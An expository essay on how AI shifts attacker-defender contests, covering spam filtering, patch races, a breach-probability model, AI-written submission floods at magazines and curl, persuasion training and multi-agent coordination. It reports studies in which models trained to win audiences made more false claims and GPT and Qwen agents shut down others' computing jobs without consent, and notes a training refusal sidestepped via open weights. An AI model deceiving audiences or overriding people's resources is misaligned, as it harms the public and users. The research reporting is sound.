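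Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes, and in spam experiments it did far better than one that ignored them. They assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter scores messages. Real opponents know less than this. They also mainly studied one move by each side, whereas the real contest goes on indefinitely.

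When a machine can rewrite spam with almost no effort, spammers can easily disguise it from filters that score a message's text. Filters then have to rely more on features that are still hard to change, such as the sender's record.

### What makes spam pay

Sending another message is profitable when

pass rate × response rate × revenue per response > cost per message

The pass rate is the share of messages that get past the filter, and the response rate is the share of delivered messages that lead to a payment.

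These rates can be extremely low. Computer scientists once infiltrated part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and tracked what its messages earned. According to Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam*, almost 350 million messages sent over 26 days led to 28 sales and $2,731.88 in revenue, or about $7.80 per million messages. Hired spammers at the time charged up to about $80 per million, a price at which the campaign would have cost some $28,000, about ten times what it brought in. It made sense only for someone who could send mail much more cheaply, such as the people who controlled the hijacked computers.

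The economics are different for tailored messages. Suppose a fraudster sends each recipient a tailored message, 1% of recipients pay, and each payment is $100.

| | A person writes | AI writes | AI writes, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | $2.00 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Expected revenue per message | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Expected profit per message | −$1.50 | $0.48 | −$0.01 |

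When a person writes the messages, the scheme loses money even if every one gets through, because a delivered message earns only $1 on average and costs $2. The cost of labour protects ordinary people, because only targets worth more than $200 are profitable. Once AI writes the messages, the filter has to let through fewer than 2% of them to make the scheme unprofitable. If the cost falls further, to a fifth of a cent, that threshold drops to 0.2%.

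A mail provider can also make spam more expensive by tracking the reputation of sending addresses. Suppose a spammer earns an average of $1 from each message that passes the filter and spends two cents on each message sent, not counting the address. If a new address costs $5 in fees and effort, and user reports make it useless after 100 messages, addresses add five cents per message. The spammer then loses money at any pass rate below 7%. Cheaper AI could reduce the two cents, but the cost of addresses would keep the threshold at 5% or higher, so sender reputation limits how much AI can help the spammer.

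AI may also raise the response rate. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* cites Microsoft's 2025 security report, which found that recipients clicked on 54% of AI-written phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and 12% of conventional ones. If payments rose in the same proportion, the stricter filter in the example would have to let through fewer than about 0.4% of the messages instead of 2%. But a click does not always lead to a loss, and the figures cover only messages that people received, so they don't show the effect of filtering.

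Good filtering can lead spammers to send more messages, even though people read fewer of them. When filters everywhere block nearly all spam, the rare message that gets through reaches an inbox with little other spam, so it has a better chance of a response.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Because the costs are for the United States alone and the revenue is global, the true ratio was probably higher than a hundred to one. Much of the cost came from maintaining a stalemate, since Rao and Reiley add that losses would have been much higher without companies' investment in filtering.

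### AI-written spam and the response to it

By 2025, AI appeared to have generated over 51% of the spam in one large collection, according to a study by Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, described in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025). The researchers ran three AI-text detectors on the emails and calibrated them on messages from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody could have used a language model to write spam. The AI share was only about 14% in business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get money or information. Criminals seemed to use AI mainly to polish their English and to produce several versions of the same message.

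Barracuda had caught all of these emails, so the study does not show how much AI-written spam reaches inboxes. Half of the spam could also come from AI without any increase in total spam, if the same senders had switched to using AI. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, sees no cause for worry as long as AI spam remains text.

Phishing volumes do not appear to have surged in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counted about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June, and the monthly total fell from 2.7 billion to 2.4 billion. The count includes only detected messages, so part of the fall could be due to phishing that the filters missed.

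Attackers have meanwhile increased their use of other channels. By the end of June, weekly fraudulent calls on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. A call bypasses mail filters and may seem to come from a colleague. Microsoft also says that people are rejecting or not answering a growing share of these calls, partly because of new protections.

Providers have added AI to their filters too. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, says that a language model trained on spam and phishing blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user reports each day. The 20% figure is hard to interpret, because a filter that already stops more than five-sixths of spam cannot stop 20% more of the same mail. It may describe one part of the system or a change in the spam itself. AI helps a filter most in reviewing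 user reports, because no staff could read that many.

### One provider sees the whole campaign

On June 1, 2026, a fraudster used automated scripts to reach more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organizations in under three hours. In some of the emails Microsoft describes, the fraudster posed as chief executives who wanted their salaries paid into a new account. These emails contained no links or attachments and passed authentication checks, which confirm where a message comes from but not whether its sender is honest. Microsoft attributes the scale to scripting and does not mention AI, so sending personalized emails in bulk does not always require a language model.

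On average, each organization received fewer than two of these emails. A company that ran its own filter would have seen one or two polite requests and had little reason to suspect them. A provider that handles mail for all the organizations sees the same sender making the same request tens of thousands of times.

Suppose one recipient in a hundred reports such an email, and a filter needs ten reports before it can safely block the sender. A company with two recipients will almost never receive that many. A provider with all 67,000 gets its ten reports after about 1,000 emails, or 1.5% of the campaign, and can block the rest. But people take time to read and report their mail. If the reports arrive an hour late, a campaign that sends its emails evenly over three hours is already a third complete. If the attacker sends faster, the provider must therefore respond faster to block the same share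 of the campaign, even when it has plenty of data.

Pooling also lets providers update everyone at once. When Google improves its filter, Gmail users get the improvement automatically, and evidence from the first people to encounter a new fraud protects those who would have encountered it later. Filters' ability to recover comes more from this pooling than from any advantage in the quality of their AI.

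Criminals depend on shared suppliers too. The Tycoon2FA service sold ready-made phishing tools until Microsoft disrupted it in March 2026. Phishing linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026, and no replacement of similar size appeared. Even at the earlier rate, Tycoon2FA would have accounted for less than 1% of the phishing that Microsoft now detects each month, so the takedown cannot have reduced the total much. But it shows that many attackers had not built their own tools and could not easily switch.

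### What pooled filtering costs

Spam filters sometimes block mail that people want. If a filter blocks one genuine message in a thousand, someone who receives 50 a day loses one about every 20 days. The sender usually does not know, and the recipient finds out only by looking in the spam folder. As AI makes fraudulent text resemble genuine text, the wording of a message is weaker evidence of whether it is genuine, and the provider has to choose between letting in more fraud and blocking more genuine mail.

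Relying on the sender's record instead puts a burden on senders who don't have one. Unspam's *Email Deliverability News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a company that sells email testing, records new limits that Microsoft announced in August for organizations using its mail service. Organizations get 10% of the normal sending quota for their first 30 days as customers and 25% from day 31 to day 60. Trial customers can write to 500 outside recipients a day, down from 5,000. If the normal quota were 2,000 recipients a day, a new shop would need 15 days to email 3,000 customers about its opening. The rule is meant to restrict criminals who open hundreds of accounts, by limiting each account, but it also delays legitimate new businesses.

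Rules for established senders have become stricter as well. According to the inbox-cleaning service Leave Me Alone, Gmail began rejecting more of the bulk mail that breaks its requirements in November 2025. In September 2026 Gmail opened a programme for verified senders, but only to US political committees. Unspam reports that a committee must authenticate its mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages. A verified committee's mail still goes to spam if the recipient reports it.

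Pooling favours large providers, since a filter with more users receives more of each campaign. The economist Joshua Gans, discussing Rao and Reiley's paper in *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012), points out that spam helped the large providers gain market share for this reason. Depending on them also means that a single fault can affect far more inboxes at once than a fault at a company that filters its own mail. Gmail, which handles a large part of the world's inboxes, had an unusually high failure rate in its spam checking on January 24, 2026, according to Leave Me Alone.

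### Software flaws and the people who must fix them

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something the software should prevent. Much of computer security had relied on the worst vulnerabilities being rare and expensive to find. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Microsoft's David Weston warned that critical vulnerabilities are becoming less scarce, according to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026).

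If both sides have the same tool, the one that uses it first has an advantage. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI tool reliably finds the same 80 of them. If the maker runs the tool before release and repairs all 80, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing. An attacker with a different tool that also finds 80% of flaws, but independently of the first, would find about 16 of the remaining 20. Defenders therefore benefit from having every tool the attackers have, which is harder than having one equally good tool.

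Most software is already in use, however, and a repair protects each copy only once its owner installs it. This is the main difference from spam filtering. A hospital has to find out which of its machines run the affected program, test the repair, and choose a time when it can restart them. Some old devices no longer get repairs.

The outcome depends on how quickly owners install repairs compared with how quickly attackers exploit the flaw. Suppose owners take D days on average to install a published repair, and those who haven't yet installed it have the same chance of doing so each day. If attackers need T days after its release to build an attack, the share of owners still exposed when the attack begins is e^(−T/D).

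| Attackers need | Owners take on average | Still exposed when the attack begins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 37% |
| 1 day | 30 days | 97% |
| 1 day | 3 days | 72% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 37% |

If attackers and owners speed up by the same factor, the gains cancel out, as in Tullock's formula. But AI mostly speeds up the attackers' analysis and programming, while owners also have to wait for tests, approvals and quiet hours. If attackers become thirty times faster, owners who install patches ten times faster are still worse off than before.

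An attacker can adapt to a defence straight away, while a defender who finds a flaw has to change a working system without breaking it. *The Adversarial Discount* points out that attacking one's own systems with AI helps but does not remove this difference.

Installing software patches faster can cause more outages. If each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, an organization that installs ten a month has about a 1% chance of an outage that month, and one that installs 200 has about an 18% chance.

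In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike had sent it to customers automatically, without trying it on a small group first. The update was a routine change to the company's threat detection and had nothing to do with flaws found by AI, so it shows only how much damage a bad update can do when it reaches everyone at once.

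Organizations can install patches more slowly without becoming less safe if they install the important ones first. In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) recommends that security teams report how much they have reduced their exposure instead of how many patches they have installed. Weston proposed avoiding part of the race by writing software in ways that rule out common memory errors, and by automating repairs. Neither side's AI can find a type of flaw that the code doesn't contain, but rewriting old software takes a long time.

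### When the race settles, and at what cost

*The Adversarial Discount* models the race between an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. In its version of Tullock's formula, the chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side has AI, and h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack. The amount the defender invests in AI is d, s measures how well the defender can use warning signs, and δ is how effective each unit of defensive AI remains once the attacker has adapted to it.

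Suppose the chance of a breach was 20% before either side used AI. If AI doubles the strength of both the attack (h = 2) and the defence (δds = 1), the chance is still 20%. But the attacker also uses AI to get around the defender's new tools. If this halves δ, the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the chance rises to 25%, and the defender has to double its investment in AI to bring it back to 20%. This loss of effectiveness is the "adversarial discount". Because of it, the attacker has more reason to invest as the defender invests more, since there is more defence to undermine.

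In the model, the race settles at a single steady state from any starting point if the attacker's gains diminish as it invests more, the defender's tools do not lose effectiveness too quickly, and neither side's best response grows without limit. Under these conditions, a defender that starts late suffers extra breaches along the way but reaches the same steady state.

The steady state can be good or bad for the defender. For illustration, let a breach be worth 100 to the attacker and cost the defender 100, and let each unit of AI cost 1. The attacker's investment a multiplies the strength of the attack by √(1 + a), and each unit of defensive AI retains 1/(1 + βa) of its effect, so a larger β means more fragile defences. Solving the model for three values of β gives the following:

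| | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Chance of a breach | Defender's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20 |
| No discount (β = 0) | 2 | 5 | 7% | 12 |
| Moderate discount (β = 0.1) | 9 | 9 | 12% | 21 |
| Severe discount (β = 1) | 18 | 6 | 45% | 51 |

With a moderate discount, breaches fall, but the defender is slightly worse off than before because security costs so much more. Fewer breaches are therefore not enough to show that AI has helped defenders. With a severe discount, the defender spends less than in the moderate case because its tools achieve so little.

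The paper's argument that only one steady state exists has a gap. The calculation assumes that the attacker chooses first and anticipates the defender's reply, whereas in the equilibrium both sides choose at once. In the table, each side's spending is the best reply to the other's, but that does not prove the general result. The paper also excludes defences that lose effectiveness exponentially, because they can lead to several steady states. In that case an early lead might last, as in lock-in.

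The model's main result concerns how well a defender combines evidence. A company has many points of entry, such as email, chat, laptops and sign-in pages. In the most pessimistic version, the defender's capacity to process warnings is fixed, so every new entry point leaves less for each of the others. The paper calculates the ratio of the effect of one more unit of attack to that of one more unit of defence, and a ratio below 1 favours the defender.

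Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a company with one entry point. With 20 entry points that the company monitors separately, the ratio rises to 10. If warnings from each entry point are fully useful at all the others, it returns to 0.5, and if they are half as useful there, it is about 0.95. The ratio changes in a similar way when the same criminals send emails and make Teams calls, depending on whether the defender connects the two.

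Evidence from other organizations helps in the same way, but a company that shares its warnings bears the cost while everyone benefits. *The Adversarial Discount* therefore predicts that companies will share too little, though this is an economic argument and not a result of the formal model. When criminals tamper with a supplier's software, customers install the tampered version themselves, so sharing does not prevent the initial breach and only helps detect what the criminals do next.

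The author, James Bono, is a principal applied researcher at Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *James Bono* page. Microsoft gathers warnings from a huge number of customers and sells security products that rely on them, so it would benefit if businesses accepted the argument for large-scale pooling. Microsoft's 2026 report also calls sharing and correlating threat intelligence one of the most powerful choices a defender can make, but this is not independent confirmation. The June fraud campaign is better evidence because its pattern was hard to see from inside any one organization.

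### Who gets defended

Better protection for some organizations can increase the danger to others. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of gaining $10 million by breaking into a bank and a 20% chance of gaining $1 million by breaking into a clinic. The bank is the better target, with an expected gain of $500,000 against the clinic's $200,000. If the bank's new AI cuts the criminal's chance there to 1%, the expected gain falls to $100,000, and the criminal turns to the clinic. *The Adversarial Discount* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that organizations spend too much on their own defences, since part of the benefit comes from diverting attackers to others.

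The clinic also suffers if attackers get better AI and it does not. Suppose an organization has a 20% chance of a breach and attacks become three times as strong. In the model, its chance rises to 43% if its defences stay the same, but remains at 20% if it triples them too. If only ten organizations in a hundred can keep up, the average chance rises to about 41%. People who write about AI security sometimes call this the dual-use gap. More capable models give more help to organizations that can use them for defence and do more harm to those that cannot. A comparison of the best attackers with the best defenders would miss this gap.

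AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected defenders test advanced capabilities before their wider release, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Microsoft, which takes part in both, presents such arrangements as a practical model in *From capability to responsibility* (2026).

This approach also benefits many organizations that don't take part, which strengthens the case for it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) points out that the target of an attack and its defender are often different organizations, since software developers and security contractors do much of the defensive work. If the maker of a widely used program fixes a flaw, even a three-person business gets the fix, though it still has to install it. The head start does little for software whose maker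 has no early access, such as a package that one volunteer maintains. Lohn also notes that smaller organizations cannot afford large teams or the most skilled defenders. He lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help.

Small organizations can close part of the gap by letting someone else run their software. A clinic that keeps its records in a cloud service is protected as soon as the provider installs a repair, just as Gmail users benefit from a better filter without doing anything. But the clinic then depends on the provider's judgement and its ability to install hundreds of repairs without an outage.

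## Costs that fall on people outside the contest

The clinic in the last example was never competing with the bank, but it becomes a target because the bank has improved its defences. Its loss is collateral damage, which can affect the decider, bystanders or the purpose of the contest.

People who decline to use AI can be rivals or bystanders. A writer who avoids AI and loses a place in a magazine to a better story written with it is a rival who lost because only one side adopted AI. But if the editor rejects the writer's story because it looks machine-written, or stops accepting stories from strangers, the writer is a bystander harmed by what other people submitted.

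When all competitors adopt AI, none may gain an advantage, but people outside the contest can still be worse off. Suppose 100 firms apply every year for ten city grants, and each year a different ten of them have an excellent project. One official chooses the winners and also handles building permits, all within a 40-hour week. Then every firm adopts AI and sends twice as many pages for the same work. If the official reads them all and still picks the ten best projects, the firms win as many grants as before, but building permits get less time and the people applying for them may wait longer.

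| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each firm spends | 20 | 20 |
| Each firm's chance of a grant, averaged over many years | 10% | 10% |
| Pages the official reads | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours the official spends on them | 20 | 30 |
| Hours left for building permits | 20 | 10 |
| Excellent projects funded | 8 | 5 |

The firms have gained no advantage over one another, but the official has to read a third faster, people who need a building permit wait longer, and the city funds fewer of the best projects.

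### Submissions that nobody has time to read

Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that anyone can submit to for free, closed its submissions on February 20, 2023. NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023) reports that it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had described the surge a few days earlier in *A Concerning Trend* (2023). The machine-written stories did not have to be accepted to do damage, because the number sent to the editors led the magazine to shut out people who had written their own.

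The magazine later reopened. Clarke (2026) reports in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* that it received 14,805 stories in 2025, about 130 a month more than the year before. The editors also suspected AI assistance or AI translation in about 130 more stories a month, so suspect stories account for practically all of the growth. These figures leave out stories that got their senders banned.

Uncanny Magazine received 2,800 stories in one two-week submission window, and its editors named AI as a big reason for the volume. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks.

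Academic conferences have so far coped by recruiting more reviewers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, while its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. The number of papers per committee member therefore fell from about 1.6 to 1.0, but nearly 19,000 more people gave up their time. Verma notes that most reviewing is unpaid and done by researchers early in their careers. AI research was growing quickly anyway, so language models explain only part of the increase in papers.

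Government agencies that ask for the public's views face the same problem. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders recall that in 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on internet regulation. Broadband companies arranged millions of fraudulent comments against it, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour. Neither side needed modern AI. However much the two sets of comments offset each other, the agency learned little from them about what the public thought. The essay cites an estimate that AI helped write a fifth of the comments the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received in 2025.

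### Good submissions are a burden too

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs inside a vast number of other products. From April 2019 the project paid bounties for reports of security flaws. Chiang (2026), in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, a Chinese-language column on how open-source projects are restricting outside contributions, reports 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in payments. In the early years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. The maintainers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading at least 20, which Stenberg blamed on careless use of AI.

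Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop on January 31, after milder measures had failed. He had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. People he banned could open a new account the next day.

Since then the false reports have almost disappeared, but the workload has grown. AI models improved over the same months, so it is hard to say how much of the change in quality came from ending the bounty. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). In one week of October, about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes the recent reports as typically correct but much too long, and says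 that all of the hundreds received in the previous few months involved AI.

Curl's security has gained from this. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first since 2023 that the project rated as high severity (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). The burden falls on the maintainers. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg calls them "strained, overloaded" and announces that the project will handle flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help. He concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, at the expense of curl's users. Those users are outside the contest, and most will never know that the policy changed.

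Even a report that a project has asked for takes work to check. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an email that Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent to curl in November, reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The project confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and Stenberg found that following the advice in the last would have created the flaw it warned about. Many of the findings came with a suggested fix and a way to reproduce the problem, which saves time, but somebody still had to assess all 45.

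### Closing, rationing and sorting

An institution that receives more submissions than it can read can stop taking them, limit how many it takes, or use AI to sort them. Each response protects the institution by shifting some of the burden to other people.

When a publisher or software project stops taking open submissions, it excludes people it does not already know. According to Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press, many small publishers closed open submissions after Clarkesworld did, and editors moved towards channels they trusted. Since February 2026 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has let projects accept changes only from existing collaborators, and since June it has let them restrict problem reports in the same way. Chiang worries more about restricting problem reports, because these are the main way for people who cannot write code to contribute. Of 221 large projects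 whose policies one website tracks, only 24 prohibit AI-generated contributions, and most of the rest accept them on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

Chiang also points out that closing a project to outsiders does little against sabotage. In the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious versions came from accounts the projects already trusted.

Entry fees exclude people who can't afford them. Suppose a magazine pays $500 for a story, and a machine-written story has one chance in 5,000 of acceptance, while a new writer's has one in 100. An entry is worth ten cents to the spammer and $5 to the writer, so a $1 fee would stop the spammer but not the writer. But a dollar matters more to some writers than to others, and some may have no way to send it. Clarke, quoted in Gizmodo, worries that the flood of machine-written stories will create barriers for new and international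 authors, whom he says short fiction needs.

A quota doesn't burden people who send little. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. As with spam, a quota works only if new accounts are hard to get. GitHub's version therefore lets projects exempt older accounts and people whose changes they have accepted before, which leaves newcomers bearing most of the limit.

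Screening stories with AI allows submissions to stay open, but it can lead to false accusations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 stories are machine-written, it flags 90 of those and nine human ones, so one accusation in 11 is false. If only ten are machine-written, it flags nine of those and about ten human ones, so more than half of the accusations are false. With the same detector, the share of accusations that are false rises as cheating becomes rarer.

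The errors may also fall more heavily on some groups. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors classed more than half as AI-written. Newer detectors do better. The one that Shah and Levy used almost never flagged American court complaints from before 2023, though nearly all of those plaintiffs were presumably writing in their usual language.

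Human suspicion does similar harm. When Clarkesworld's editors suspect that a story was written with AI but are not certain, they reject it and mark its author for closer scrutiny. This is a sensible way to save time, but the marked authors will include some who used no AI and some who wrote a story in their own language and had a machine translate it. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human and machine writing apart. They expect publications that want only human work to rely on authors they already trust, which would shut out writers those publications don't know.

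Rules about AI are also hard to enforce on the people who judge a contest. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where the organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. In a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted a use that their policy forbade. Only 1,486 of the 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true rates could be quite different.

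The two policies led to almost identical decisions on papers. This is mildly reassuring about limited AI help, but it is little evidence about leaving the whole judgement to a machine. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes how weak such tools still are. If authors learn what fools the tool, it will favour those who are good at fooling it.

Curl has a better method for proposed changes to its code. No human reviews a change until it has passed about 200 automatic tests. The tests check the work regardless of who or what wrote it, so nobody is accused and newcomers aren't excluded. This works only where a machine can check quality easily, and no such tests exist for short stories.

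### The people whom cheap text lets in

Much of the extra text comes from people who had something to say but could not say it well enough. Schneier and Sanders note that agencies easily dismiss general comments but take specific ones seriously, and that most people lack the time to learn the details. AI supplies those details, so a larger number of comments may represent the public better.

The effect depends on who sent the extra comments and how the agency chooses which to read. Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments. It used to receive 900 from organized groups and 100 from ordinary residents, and it read them all. With AI, 600 residents send comments.

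| What the agency receives and does | Residents' comments read |
|---|---|
| Before AI: 1,000 comments, reads all | 100 |
| 1,500 comments, reads 1,000 at random | 400 |
| 1,500 comments, reads only those from known groups | 0 |
| 1,500 comments plus 8,500 that a lobbyist sent under invented names, reads 1,000 at random | 60 |

AI makes comments easier to write, which helps residents as long as each comment represents a real person and the agency doesn't use reputation to decide which comments get its attention. If either condition fails, residents are worse off than before AI, even though they can now write better comments. The agency could remove comments submitted under invented names by checking identities, which would probably do more good than trying to detect AI, since residents use AI too. But identity checks would also discourage people who have reason to fear giving their name.

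### Training models to win

In those cases, the damage came from the amount of text, but competition can also change what the text contains. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience.

The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from real news articles. For each one, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, the trained model competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new items for each task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. These are the results of the second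 method:

| Task | Model | Trained model's win rate | False claims before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One post raised the death toll in a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The percentages in the paper's summary are relative, which can make small changes look large. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama is from 2.3 to 2.6 messages in every hundred, but the 189% rise for Qwen on social media is large in absolute terms too.

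El and Zou mostly measured one-sided adoption, in which a trained model faces an untrained one. The closest evidence for two trained rivals is a comparison between the two training methods, in which the better method won only 50.2% to 51.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.2% to 55.0% against untrained models. So most of the advantage disappears when the rival is also trained, but the false claims mostly remain. If two candidates both used the trained Qwen model, neither would gain votes from it, and voters would read about seven false statements in every hundred instead of about six.

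The models were small, and the simulated audience could not look anything up. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers and voters sometimes punish a lie. They tested real people only on sales, where the trained Llama model won 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same share as in the simulation. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but false claims in elections did not increase on average.

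The rivals have little reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but an AI supplier can intervene. OpenAI's training service refused El and Zou's election job because of its subject. However, it had no comparable block on sales or social media jobs, and a campaign can avoid the refusal by training a model whose weights anyone can download, as El and Zou did.

### An agent for each person

People can also harm a shared resource when nobody is trying to beat anybody. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single AI agent that served a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In one, researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers queued to add code before a deadline, urgent patients sought appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordered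 food or booked trips together. The team's agents could send each other messages. For Claude Opus 5, the group results, as a share of the best possible, were:

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person asked for something, such as to pay more so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

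With the computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. This often raised the group's total but would anger the people affected. In the group bookings, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. At the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better without a message channel (81%) than with one (70%).

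Identical agents can also make the same choice when they should spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents separately chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.0 jobs to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number did not produce this gain, and a third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever the researchers did.

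Paliskara and colleagues closed much of the gap with simple rules. At the clinic, telling agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. When they reran failed group orders, 73% succeeded if the agent had to read its messages before checking out, compared with 46% without that rule. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made no difference, although a leader helped a great deal with the computing budget. Each setting needed a different fix, and someone with authority over the shared system had to put it in place.

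The experiments show that separate agents do worse than one shared agent. But no group of people did the same tasks, so the experiments don't show whether separate agents do worse than the researchers, patients and friends would have done by talking to each other. A single agent for everyone is also not always available. It sees every request and decides whose matters most, so people whose interests conflict may prefer an agent of their own, even if the result is worse.

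## Which AI risks correct themselves

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks the best way to make AI safe is to give everyone their own AI agent. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business.

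The general argument is that AI makes people both more dangerous and better protected, because those under threat can use it too. If danger and protection grow together, many risks will correct themselves, meaning they will shrink as AI spreads to the people they threaten, without new rules and before anyone suffers irreversible harm.

To stop hackers and bioterrorists, however, Zuckerberg writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than the criminals they face, for instance by running the same models on more computing power. He made the same argument in 2024, when Time reported his view that well-equipped institutions could use open models to keep bad actors in check. In the same article, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist, replied that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Making lawyers equal requires only that everyone gets the tool, but keeping defenders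 stronger requires someone to decide who the defenders are and to keep them ahead.

### What has to be true

The hopeful argument depends on five premises, and each has already failed somewhere in the contests over votes, lawsuits, trades and software.

| Premise | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| Someone who opposes the threat can adopt AI | People who never reply when a debt collector sues them |
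| That opponent gains as much as the threat does | A clinic that installs repairs more slowly than attackers build attacks |
| The opponent adopts before irreversible harm | A campaign that answers a rival's AI after the vote |
| The resulting balance is acceptable | Trading firms that all pay for more speed and gain nothing |
| Outsiders are spared | Volunteers who must check a flood of AI-written bug reports |

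If all five premises hold, the risk corrects itself. A trader's edge from being the first to read headlines with a language model is probably an example. If a premise fails but people can repair the damage, rules or spending can correct the risk, as page limits can in court. If the harm is irreversible and may come before the defenders are ready, only acting in advance helps.

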